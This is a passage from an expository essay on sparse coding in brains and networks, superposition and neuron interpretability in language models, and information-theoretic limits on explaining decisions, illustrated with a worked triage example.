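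The direction of the effect supports the theory better than its size does. Vinje and Gallant's measure is roughly one minus the Treves-Rolls value, so 0.6 corresponds to a Treves-Rolls value of about 0.4. This is only slightly sparser than an exponential distribution, which has a value of 0.5, and far less sparse than Lennie's energy-efficient 3 percent.

### Concept cells

The best evidence for Barlow's word-like cells comes from people. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in patients with severe epilepsy to find where the seizures begin. The electrodes often go in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that is important for memory. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Leila Reddy and colleagues recorded from such electrodes in eight patients for *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005). In the first session, they showed each patient about 94 pictures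 of people, places, animals and objects, six times each. In the second, they showed several different pictures of whatever had made a neuron respond.

Electrodes recorded 993 units, each either a single cell or a small group of cells that the electrode could not separate. Of these units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and around 50 of those 132 responded to varied pictures of the same person or thing. One cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Because her name and her face have no pattern of light and dark in common, the cell cannot have been detecting a particular pattern.

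People had joked since the 1960s about a "grandmother cell" that fires only for one's grandmother, and journalists now thought someone had found one. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a strict definition of such a cell by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers. Under this definition, the unit codes for one familiar thing, does not directly contribute to representing anything else, and, most attractively for an observer, has an output that one can interpret without looking at other units.

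A famous neuron responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but, as *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* recounts, not when she was pictured with her former husband Brad Pitt. It also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the series *Friends*. An observer who labelled the cell "Jennifer Aniston" would therefore have missed her in the picture with Pitt and wrongly inferred that she was in the picture of Kudrow.

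A short calculation shows why the label was risky from the start. Suppose a cell responds to 1 in every 200 things its owner knows. Someone who knows 20,000 people, places and objects then has 100 that excite the cell. Show this person 100 of the 20,000 at random, and the chances are:

| Number of pictures that excite the cell | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 61 percent |
| Exactly one | 30 percent |
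| Two or more | 9 percent |

Among cells that respond at all, 77 percent respond to exactly one picture. Each of these looks like a cell for one celebrity but also responds to about 99 other things that the experimenters did not show. The experimenters also chose many pictures to suit the patients' interests, which makes responses more likely but doesn't help to find the other things a cell responds to.

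In *Sparse representation in the human medial temporal lobe* (2006), Stephen Waydo and colleagues used the number of responses found in such recordings to estimate that each cell responds to about half a percent of the things a person recognises. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, that is roughly 50 to 150 per cell. With about a billion neurons in the region, each thing excites millions of cells.

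The estimate is rough. If all 993 units in the 2005 recordings were equally selective, the 132 that responded would imply a share of only 0.15 percent, or 15 to 45 things per cell. Such estimates are pushed up because recordings miss silent cells and the pictures show familiar faces, while a strict test for a response pushes them down. But no plausible correction would reduce dozens of things per cell to one, and even a share of 1 in 10,000 would leave up to three.

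In *The Value of Failure in Science*, Barwich treats grandmother cells as an idea that never succeeded, and quotes a report that Quian Quiroga does not regard his cells as grandmother cells in the original sense. Roy (2020), in a commentary on the paper, rejects the verdict of failure. The dispute is partly about the definition of a grandmother cell. A cell that fires for Aniston and Kudrow might have one meaning, such as "the cast of *Friends*", and someone who allows such meanings can count many more cells as grandmother cells. But the observer then has to work out the meaning from everything the cell responds to, and a test with a hundred pictures reveals very little of that.

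Concept cells are therefore good evidence for a sparse distributed code, but not for a local one. They are much easier to interpret than a random sparse code because the things a cell responds to are sometimes related. An observer still needs other cells to tell Jennifer Aniston from Lisa Kudrow when one cell responds to both.

### Mixed selectivity

In the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and for following rules, many cells do not fit even a loose label. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), Mattia Rigotti, Omri Barak and colleagues analysed recordings of 237 prefrontal cells. Monkeys saw two different objects from a set of four, one after the other, and had to remember the objects and their order. In one version of the task they judged whether a second sequence was the same, and in the other they picked out the objects by looking at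 them. The 12 possible sequences and two versions gave 24 conditions.

Many cells responded to combinations of object, position and task. A cell might fire for a certain object only when that object came first, and only in one version of the task. Rigotti and colleagues call this nonlinear mixed selectivity, because the cell's response is not the sum of separate responses to the object, its position and the task.

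The triage network shows why such cells are useful. As explained earlier, a weighted sum of a fever unit and a confusion unit cannot pick out patients with exactly one of the two findings, and adding a unit that holds their sum does not help. Adding a unit that switches on only when both findings are present does, because fever plus confusion minus twice the new unit equals 1 for patients with exactly one finding and 0 for everyone else. With this unit, a weighted sum and a threshold can carry out all 16 ways of dividing the four kinds of patient into two groups, compared with 14 without it.

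Rigotti and colleagues applied the same idea to the 24 conditions. They counted how many ways a weighted sum of the cells' activity could divide the conditions, and used that count to estimate the number of dimensions the activity occupied. This number was close to the maximum when the monkeys answered correctly and fell when they made mistakes. On those trials, the objects could still be identified from the cells' activity, but the nonlinear mixing had shrunk. This suggests that the monkeys needed the mixing to do the task, although a correlation with errors can't prove it.

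A code with so many dimensions poses a different problem for an observer than a cell that responds to a long list of things. A weighted sum of the cells' activity can read out almost any grouping of the conditions, including ones that nobody would think of and that the monkey has no use for. Being able to read out a grouping is therefore very weak evidence that the brain uses it.

Defenders of readable cells can fairly reply that whether a cell looks mixed depends on which variables the experimenter chose. A cell for "fever with confusion" looks mixed to someone who varies the two findings separately, but a doctor who thinks of the combination as a sign of sepsis would call it pure. Defenders can also point to *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* (Hirokawa et al., 2019), which reported that cells in the frontal cortex of rats fell into distinct groups,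 with similar responses within each group, a more orderly pattern than random mixing would produce.

The other reply is that mixed cells can be sparse too. Barak, Rigotti and Fusi, in *The sparseness of mixed selectivity neurons controls the generalization-discrimination trade-off* (2013), modelled cells that mix their inputs at random. These cells must respond differently to inputs that need different treatment, but similarly to noisy versions of the same input. In all the realistic cases they analysed, the best compromise was for each cell to respond to about a tenth of the inputs. So Barlow could be right that few cells should be active but wrong that each should have a meaning like that of a word.

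### The case against sparse coding as a general principle

In *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain* (2015), Anton Spanne and Henrik Jörntell argue that neuroscientists had nearly agreed that sparse coding has only benefits, and had neglected its drawbacks. The main drawback is poorer generalisation, a problem that is more severe in local codes. They argue that a brain can get fast learning and a large memory by other means, such as inhibitory cells and synapses that stay silent until learning recruits them. They also question the experimental evidence for sparse coding and the usefulness of sparseness as a measure.

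The cerebellum helps coordinate movement, and its granule cells are the most numerous neurons in the brain. Laura Knogler and colleagues observed these cells in young zebrafish, and the title of their 2017 paper calls the cells' representations of sensation and movement "dense". This counts against an influential theory that granule cells use a very sparse code to keep memories apart.

Flies provide the best example on the other side, because researchers have changed the sparseness in their brains and observed the effect on behaviour. Each smell activates only a small share of the Kenyon cells, which store a fly's memories of odours. A single large neuron on each side of the brain responds to their activity and inhibits all of them, a cruder version of the competition in Rozell's algorithm. In *Sparse, decorrelated odor coding in the mushroom body enhances learned odor discrimination* (2014),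 Andrew Lin and colleagues disrupted this feedback. The Kenyon cells' responses became denser and more alike, and the flies could no longer learn to tell similar odours apart, though they could still learn to distinguish very different ones.

That result fits Spanne and Jörntell's trade-off as well as it fits the sparse coding theory. Sparseness helps when an animal must treat similar things differently, but is a disadvantage when the animal should treat them alike. The mixture of these problems may differ between parts of the brain, so sparse activity in one region is weak evidence about activity in another.

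### Dictionaries fitted to recordings

Olshausen and Field learned a dictionary from images and then compared it with cells. One can also learn a dictionary directly from neural recordings. Each input is then the activation vector of the recorded neurons at one moment, rather than the pixels of an image patch, and each dictionary entry is a pattern of activity across neurons. If the brain mixes its features across cells, these entries might be easier to interpret than individual cells.

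*Identifying interpretable latent factors with sparse component analysis* (Zimnik et al., 2024) describes a method that looks for patterns of neural activity that are each active only part of the time and that point in directions at right angles to one another. The method uses no information about the task. Zimnik and colleagues applied it to the motor cortex of monkeys that were reaching or turning a pedal, and to the nervous system of a small worm. In the reaching task, it separated activity related to preparing a movement from activity related to making it. Earlier methods could also do this, but only after the experimenter had marked which moments belonged to which stage.

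Requiring perpendicular directions limits what such a method can find, because there can be no more of them than recorded neurons. It therefore can't separate all the features in a code that stores more features than it has units. An overcomplete dictionary could in principle, but it needs far more data, and most recordings cover a few hundred cells out of millions. Two features that differ only in unrecorded cells will look like one. The algorithm finds the patterns without supervision, but the experimenters named them "preparation" and "movement" by comparing them with what the monkey was doing, so they would have had no name for a pattern that matched nothing in its visible behaviour.

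## How sparse features are packed into few units

Superposition stores more features than there are units by giving the features overlapping directions. This causes interference, because a feature that is present also shifts the readouts of the features it overlaps with. But when most features are absent most of the time, overlapping features seldom occur together, and a threshold can filter out the interference from a single feature.

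The smallest case has two findings and one unit. Suppose fever adds 1 to the unit's activation and rash subtracts 1, so that a positive activation indicates fever and a negative one indicates rash. If a patient has both, they cancel out and the readout misses both. If each finding is present independently with probability p, this code makes 2p² errors per patient on average, while a unit that represents fever and ignores rash makes p errors. At p = 0.05, packing both findings into the unit makes 0.005 errors instead of 0.05, a tenth as many. At p = 0.3 it makes 0.18 instead of 0.3, and at p = 0.5 the two error rates are equal.

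### Five findings in two units

All five triage findings fit into two units if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart:

| Finding | Angle | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0° | 1.00 | 0 |
| Cough | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Rash | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Low blood pressure | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Confusion | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

A patient's activation vector is the sum of the directions of her findings. The readout for a finding multiplies each unit's activation by the finding's entry for that unit and adds the two results to get the dot product. It then subtracts 0.309 and sets any negative result to zero. The number 0.309, the cosine of 72 degrees, is how much one finding raises the dot products of its two neighbours on the circle.

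| Patient | Units 1 and 2 | Fever | Cough | Rash | Low blood pressure | Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough only | 0.31, 0.95 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fever and cough | 1.31, 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fever and rash | 0.19, 0.59 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A finding on its own gives a positive readout for itself and zero for the rest. The subtraction lowers the positive value from 1 to 0.69, so all that matters is whether a readout is above zero. The readout is also correct when two neighbours, such as fever and cough, occur together. Fever and rash, which are not neighbours, largely cancel. Their sum points in the direction of cough, so the readout is positive for cough, which the patient doesn't have, and zero for the two findings she does have. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the same mistake in a two-neuron code for everyday concepts,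 where "dog" and "heart" together may come out as "apple".

Five of the ten possible pairs of findings are not neighbours, so the chance of a false reading is 5p²(1 − p)³, where p is the probability that each finding is present. That is about 1.1 percent when p is 0.05 and about 15 percent when p is 0.3. The readout never adds a false finding for patients with three or more findings, but it often misses some of the findings they have. Counting these misses as errors leaves the error rate at about 1.1 percent when p is 0.05 but raises it to 25 percent when p is 0.3.

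The 1.1 percent error rate makes the code look better than it is, because at p = 0.05, 77 percent of patients have no findings and 20 percent have only one. About half of those with two or more get a wrong readout. Some of these errors would also change the admission decision. A patient with low blood pressure and a fever is read as having only confusion, so she would be sent home under the admission rule. A patient with a rash and confusion is read as having low blood pressure and would be admitted.

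### A network that learns to pack

Nobody has to design such an arrangement by hand. Nelson Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), trained a very small network to squeeze a list of features x into fewer units h and then rebuild the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the weight matrix W is the direction of one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, gives the dot product of h with every feature's direction. The vector b adds an adjustable offset to each result, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The triage readout has this form, with every offset equal to −0.309.

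In the training data, each feature was absent with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimised the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on some features than on others. The best-known demonstration used five features of decreasing importance and two units:

| How often each feature is absent | Features stored | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
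| Never | The two most important | At right angles |
| 80 percent of the time | The four most important | Two pairs, with opposite directions in each pair |
| 90 percent of the time | All five | A pentagon |

When the features were always present, the network stored the most important ones and dropped the rest, like the compact codes described earlier. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, even though they interfered with each other. A version without the ReLU did not use superposition at any level of sparsity, because it had no threshold to remove small amounts of interference.

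In larger models with equally important features, the directions formed regular shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons, and often switched abruptly from one shape to another as sparsity changed. Elhage and colleagues also found that correlated features tended to get directions at right angles or close together, and features that seldom occurred together tended to get opposite ones. If many patients in the triage example had both fever and rash, a better code would make those two neighbours, which would eliminate the false coughs.

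The experiment showed that superposition can arise from ordinary training and that sparsity encourages it. But Elhage and colleagues chose the features themselves and trained the network only to reproduce them. A language model comes with no list of features to check its directions against, so the toy model could not show how much superposition a language model contains.

### The link to compressed sensing

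Engineers use the same principle in compressed sensing, which recovers a long list of numbers from far fewer measurements if nearly all the numbers are zero. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the whole list. If the weights are random and k of the list's n entries are nonzero, the number of measurements needed is roughly proportional to k × log(n/k). For 20 nonzero entries out of 10,000, this expression is about 124, and multiplying by the constant of proportionality gives a few hundred measurements. In a network, the features correspond to the list and the units to the measurements, so a few hundred units could in principle represent any 20 of 10,000 features at once.

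Compressed sensing relies on a decoder that searches for a sparse list consistent with the measurements, usually by repeated calculation, as in the circuit of competing units described earlier. The next layer of an ordinary network, however, makes only one pass of weighted sums and thresholds, so it may fail to read features that an iterative decoder could recover from the same activations.

In the false cough example, a patient with fever and rash gives activations of 0.19 and 0.59, and a patient with a cough gives 0.31 and 0.95. These vectors point in the same direction but differ in length, so a decoder restricted to findings of 0 or 1 can distinguish them. Of the 32 possible patients, only the one with no findings and the one with all five share an activation vector. But if coughs can be mild, a cough of strength 0.62 gives the same activations as fever with rash. No decoder could then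 tell the two patients apart, and one that picks the sparsest list would choose the cough. Guaranteed recovery of any two graded findings takes at least four units.

Superposition thus gives a precise meaning to the claim that sparseness makes a code opaque, but here the features are sparse, not the activity of the units. Two units are enough to represent the five findings because patients have few findings at a time, yet four of the five activate both units. The rarer the features are, the more of them a network can pack into the same units, and the more features each unit responds to. An observer needs the dictionary to read this code, as with the earlier code of three mixed units. Whether the dictionary can be worked out from the activations alone is a separate problem.

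### Muddled units without packing, and packing without muddle

Polysemantic units led researchers to superposition, and the two are easy to confuse. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats superposition as one of several explanations for polysemantic units. The simplest alternative is a code whose features are at right angles to each other but do not line up with the units. Suppose that fever adds 0.71 to both of two units, while cough adds 0.71 to one and subtracts it from the other. Both units respond to both findings, but there are as many units as findings, and the findings do not interfere with each other. The three mixed triage units described earlier also need no superposition, since they hold three findings.

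Superposition can also occur without polysemantic units. A unit's activation could rise with fever and fall when a patient's temperature is dangerously low. The unit would then represent two findings, which could share it without interfering because no patient has both at once. Any doctor would still call it a temperature unit. But temperature could equally be counted as a single feature, in which case the unit involves no superposition. How much superposition there is therefore depends partly on how the observer counts features.

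In some parts of a network, single units also have no special status. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer has a privileged basis if something about its design, such as a threshold applied to each unit separately, encourages features to line up with individual units. The two units in their toy network have no such threshold. Rotating the whole pentagon by 20 degrees would change which findings activate which unit but leave every readout unchanged, so it makes little sense to ask what either unit means. The question makes more sense for the neurons in a language model's MLP layers, because those layers pass each neuron's input separately through a function similar to a threshold. Most of the current dispute is about those neurons.

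### The cat-and-car neuron reconsidered

The standard example of a polysemantic unit comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others reported in 2020 that one of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They suggested superposition as the reason, and much of the field then switched from studying single neurons to training dictionaries.

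On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew that reading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls informal and a "working hypothesis". He argues that neurons mostly group related things together, and that researchers mistook this for arbitrary packing. He thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a pointed V shape, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes inhibit it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and reports that a revision of 30 October clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars.

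The new label is better than "cat or car" because it covers images that the old label would not lead anyone to expect. But seeing the neuron fire still isn't enough for an observer to tell a cat from a car, the same problem as with the Aniston and Kudrow cell.

Cammarata has a more general explanation, which he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who examines only the final neuron sees two triggers that seem unrelated. In another case, quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, a neuron responded mostly to "pr" but also to scrambled-looking strings in web addresses. Cammarata decoded the strings and found that they contained "pr" words.

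His best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1 with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, while keeping its size and training data the same. He had found almost none of the last-layer neurons interpretable in the original network, but he found 99 to 100 percent of them easy to interpret in the new one. If a shortage of units had caused the mixing, a network of the same size should have been about as mixed. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds, but their neurons did not combine unrelated things. That is closer to a compact code than to superposition. This evidence is weakened by the fact that "easy to interpret" is largely his own judgement.

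Some evidence from InceptionV1 also supports the older view. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a dictionary from activations, split some of its polysemantic neurons into features that each seem to have one meaning. The autoencoders also produced curve detectors that filled gaps in the set found in single neurons. But splitting a neuron doesn't prove that the network packed several features into it. A dictionary could divide a V-shape neuron into "V shape on a cat" and "V shape on a car" even if later layers treat the two the same.

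### The audits of language models

Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, called poles, separately. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He warns that these shares depend on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations the audit includes. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines.

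A high share of clean poles is compatible with some superposition. In the one-unit code at the start of this section, fever was positive and rash was negative. An audit by poles would count both poles as clean because each represents one finding, even though the two findings are unrelated and share a unit. This does no harm if the observer always notes the sign, but it means that 90 percent of poles being clean does not imply that 90 percent of neurons are.

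He also returned to GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons, of which his 2023 project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7 percent. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now estimates that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning. The sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether the two figures measure the same thing. thezvi makes this point about the more widely quoted jump from 1.7 to 90 percent, which compares different models as well as different standards. Much of the improvement remains when the comparison is limited to GPT-2 XL, but better tools and a looser definition of "one meaning" could both have contributed to it.

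Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the idea is too generous. IBTimes UK reports that he finds the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. According to Hindustan Times, he also worries that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they have found all of it, and that a harmless-looking neuron might do something harmful in combination with another. Better labels for single neurons would not answer this second objection, because combinations of neurons can matter even if every neuron has one clear meaning.

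### Tests since the essay

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many specialised sub-networks. They asked what each neuron does in the network's computation, rather than whether the texts that activate it look alike. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the others, though they grant that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

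To address the worry about weak activations, Tigges and colleagues also set the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each pass through the model. The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent, which makes it more reasonable to label a neuron by its strong activations. However, a small average increase could hide a large effect on a few unusual inputs. Using their short descriptions of neurons, another model judged with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which is easy to tell apart from a passage about, say, Colorado.

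Replying to both Goodfire texts, testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one purpose of this research was to anticipate bad behaviour in unforeseen situations. Descriptions that work on ordinary text are weaker evidence about those situations.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) independently supported part of the claim by examining what neurons add to a model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". Judged only by what activates it, the neuron looks like a textbook case of polysemanticity, and an automated description of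 what activates it does not mention John. In the five-in-two triage code, by contrast, raising unit 1 always raises the readouts for fever, cough and confusion together. If neurons in language models were packed that tightly, we would expect such mixed contributions to be common.

Even readable neurons may be too numerous to explain a decision. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous post of 28 November, repeated the companion paper's sparsity test on 23 open models. It measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token, a word or piece of a word, if its loss is to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. In the four families without experts, the share of neurons needed fell as models grew, in Gemma 3 from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. The number of neurons rose all the same:

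| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The post's title claims more than these figures can support, since they don't show whether any neuron has unrelated meanings. They do show that even neurons with single, clear meanings would be of limited use to an observer. Listing every neuron needed to account for one token in the largest Gemma model would take 286,000 entries, too many for anyone to read even if every label were perfect.

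inneratom-ai also found a reason to be careful with mixture-of-experts models. Their neurons look unusually selective, but only on the text that the router sends them. In two such models, sorting the same text with a standard clustering method instead made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent cleanness there came from the sorting. The post had not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends less on which token is being processed. It announced a labelling study to test the 90 percent figure, with results still to come.

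## The argument that efficient codes limit explanation

The claim that efficient codes make decisions hard to explain rests on three premises:

1. An efficient decision code keeps little beyond what the decision needs.
2. Nobody can recover what the code has dropped from the code alone.
3. Explaining a decision takes more than the decision itself.

If all three claims hold, a system left with only its code cannot give the basis of its decision. Only the claim about recovery is a theorem, and it is conditional. Experiments would have to show how much information efficient codes discard, and the amount an explanation needs depends on what the person asking wants to know.

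### The argument on the triage rule

Suppose all 32 combinations of findings are equally likely. An observer who knows nothing about a patient then has 5 bits of doubt, the base-2 logarithm of 32. The triage rule, low blood pressure or fever with confusion, admits 20 of the 32. A code with a single unit for the verdict barely reduces the doubt about an admitted patient, while a code with one unit for each clause of the rule does better:

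| Code | Reading | Patients still possible | Bits of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Admit | 20 | 4.3 |
| Verdict only | Don't admit | 12 | 3.6 |
| One unit per clause | Low blood pressure only | 12 | 3.6 |
| One unit per clause | Fever with confusion only | 4 | 2 |
| One unit per clause | Both | 4 | 2 |
| One unit per clause | Neither | 12 | 3.6 |

A code is sufficient for a decision if it determines the decision. It is also minimal if it merges all inputs that lead to the same decision. The minimal sufficient code for admission is therefore the verdict itself. The two clause units are sufficient but not minimal, because they separate patients who get the same verdict. Taken strictly, the first premise implies that an efficient system encodes only its answer.

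The theorem behind the second premise is the data-processing inequality. Mutual information, written I(X; Z), is the average number of bits by which seeing Z reduces the doubt about X. If X is the patient's findings, it is 0.95 bits for the verdict and 1.81 bits for the clause units. Now let a later stage write an explanation E using Z, with no other route to X. The inequality states that

I(X; E) ≤ I(X; Z)

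The later stage cannot distinguish between two patients with the same code. It could expand "admit" into a fluent paragraph about infection, but the paragraph would contain no more information about the patient than the word did.

However, most of the 4.3 bits of doubt about an admitted patient are irrelevant to explaining her admission. Two of them concern cough and rash, which play no part in the rule. Another 0.95 concern whether a patient with low blood pressure, but not both fever and confusion, has fever alone, confusion alone or neither, which made no difference to her admission. The remaining 1.37 bits concern which clauses of the rule she met. An explanation needs only these, and the clause units supply all of them. "Low blood pressure only" fits 12 possible patients, but the rule admits all 12 for the same reason. A code can therefore drop most of the information about a patient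 and still keep the basis of the decision.

### Rules that had lost their reasons

An older version of the argument comes from expert systems, programs whose rules people wrote by hand from specialists' knowledge. MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections and antibiotics in the 1970s, could explain its advice by showing the rules it had used. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, William Clancey (1993) recalls that soon after joining the project in 1975, he wrote an essay on why one short rule was so hard to understand. The rule barred tetracycline for patients under seven. It didn't include the reason, which is that the drug can permanently stain teeth that are still forming.

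Clancey (1983), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, generalised from such cases. MYCIN's rules went straight from findings to conclusions. Clancey saw them as underlying models of disease turned into procedures, and argued that only those models could justify the rules. The order of the conditions in a rule could also reflect a strategy that the program didn't represent anywhere. He discovered the problem when he tried to use MYCIN's explanations to teach students and was surprised at how little those explanations could do.

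Wallis and Shortliffe note that rules designed for efficiency often omit causal mechanisms that experts know and a novice may need. MYCIN's rule for giving carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside, for instance, omits the fact that the two drugs reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. Swartout argued more generally, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, that programmers need the knowledge that justifies a program only while writing it, so it never appears in the code. Swartout's remedy, in *XPLAIN* (1983), was to have an automatic programmer write the program from facts and principles about the domain and record each step as a source of justifications. The work grew out of Swartout's attempt to explain an existing program that adjusted doses of the heart drug digitalis.

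MYCIN could list the rules behind its advice, so anyone could read the basis of a decision, but it had lost the reasons the rules were good ones. This loss is different from the one-bit triage code's. Efficient code may leave out that kind of justification even when every step is visible, and a trained network may never have had it. Suppose a network learned from old prescriptions alone not to give tetracycline to small children. The fact that the drug can discolor developing teeth would have played no part in its training, so a complete record of that training would not supply it.

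How much such justifications prove is also debatable. Clancey later described them as design rationales supplied after the fact, which help people interpret and improve a rule but do not show that it is correct.

### How much trained networks discard

The best-known form of the first premise is the information bottleneck, developed by Naftali Tishby and others. On this view, a good code keeps the information in the input that helps predict the answer and drops as much of the rest as possible. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that small networks did this in two phases, first fitting the training data and then compressing their representation of the input. They linked the compression to the networks' success on new cases. Andrew Saxe and colleagues disputed this in 2018, finding compression mainly in networks whose units' output levels off at both extremes, and generally not in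 those with ReLU units, which are more common in practice. Networks that did not compress could handle new cases just as well.

The amount of information discarded depends on how precisely one reads the activations. A network with no randomness loses information only where two inputs produce exactly the same activation vector. In the code described earlier that fits five findings into two units, this happens for one pair among the 32 patients, so exact readings preserve 4.94 of the 5 bits. Rounding the activations or reading them through noise loses more. A measured loss may therefore reflect how the activations were read as much as the network itself.

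A network can also perform well without discarding information about its input. In 2018, Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier in which every step before the final readout is reversible, so one can reconstruct the image from the network's last internal representation. It was about as accurate as comparable ordinary networks.

The range of a system's tasks matters too. If the triage network must also choose a ward and order tests, a sufficient code has to distinguish all patients for whom any of these decisions would differ. A language model must be able to continue a text in almost any direction, and a detail that seems irrelevant now may determine a word a page later. The premise is therefore most plausible for the last stage of a system that performs a single task, and much less plausible for the middle stages of a general-purpose system.

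### What else the observer may hold

The data-processing inequality applies only if the code is the explainer's only access to the input. An observer who has the patient's chart already has all 5 bits, whatever the code has dropped. The chart alone is not enough, because there are about 4.3 billion ways to assign verdicts to 32 patients, and learning one patient's verdict rules out only half of them. But an observer with the chart and the weights can rerun the case, changing one finding at a time. Earlier layers also help, because an observer who has recorded the two clause units still has their separate values after the next unit merges them.

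*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) overlooks this condition. It applies the inequality to a model and a simpler function that approximates it, and concludes that the simpler function's output cannot carry more information about the input than the model's output does. The inequality doesn't apply here, because the simpler function computes its output from the input, not from the model's output. For example, "admit if blood pressure is low" approximates the triage rule and agrees with it on 28 of the 32 patients. It admits exactly half of the 32 patients, so its verdict carries 1 bit about the findings, slightly more than the 0.95 bits in the triage rule's verdict.

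The condition holds in some ordinary situations. A hospital might store verdicts and delete charts. A neuroscientist might record a few cells late in a pathway and nothing upstream. The part of a system that writes explanations might receive only the code. In these cases, no improvement in the explainer can overcome the limit. But storing the chart, or connecting the explainer to an earlier layer, would remove the limit without making the decision code less efficient.

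### How short an explanation can be

If explanations had to be long, even a code that kept a good deal of information would not keep enough. In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) give a precise way to measure the length of an explanation. They fix some of the inputs at their actual values, fill in the rest at random, and check how often the decision stays the same. The explanation is the smallest set of fixed inputs that keeps the decision the same often enough.

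By this measure the triage rule has very short explanations. For any patient with low blood pressure, fixing that one finding guarantees admission. For a feverish, confused patient with normal blood pressure, fixing the fever alone gives admission 75 percent of the time, and fixing both the fever and the confusion guarantees it. For a patient who goes home, the explanation also takes two findings, normal blood pressure and either no fever or no confusion. So the third premise is true of this rule, but the extra material is only one or two findings.

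*Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) is less hopeful about large models. People can take in only so much before an explanation overwhelms them, so the larger the model, the more an explanation of it must leave out. But Sarkar also gives the example of an employee who is late because the bus was cancelled. That short explanation is enough, without any description of the employee's brain, because the question was why the employee was late rather than on time.

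The length of a good explanation therefore depends on the question as well as the system. One line may be enough to explain which findings mattered, whatever the size of the network, but explaining how the network computed its answer may take more. The largest Gemma 3 model, for example, needs 286,000 neurons for a single token.

Even when a short explanation exists, finding it can be hard. Checking one candidate set means considering every way of filling in the other inputs, and there are vastly many candidate sets. Macdonald and colleagues show that the problem is complete for the class NP^PP, which computer scientists believe is considerably harder than NP. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can even guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the shortest, where d is the number of inputs and α is any fixed number between 0 and 1. With 10,000 inputs and α at one half, that factor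 is 100.

These are worst-case results, proved with specially constructed circuits. The same paper offers a heuristic that beat established methods at finding short explanations on two sets of images. But the difficulty still matters to the debate about codes, because an observer would face it even with complete access to a system that had discarded nothing.

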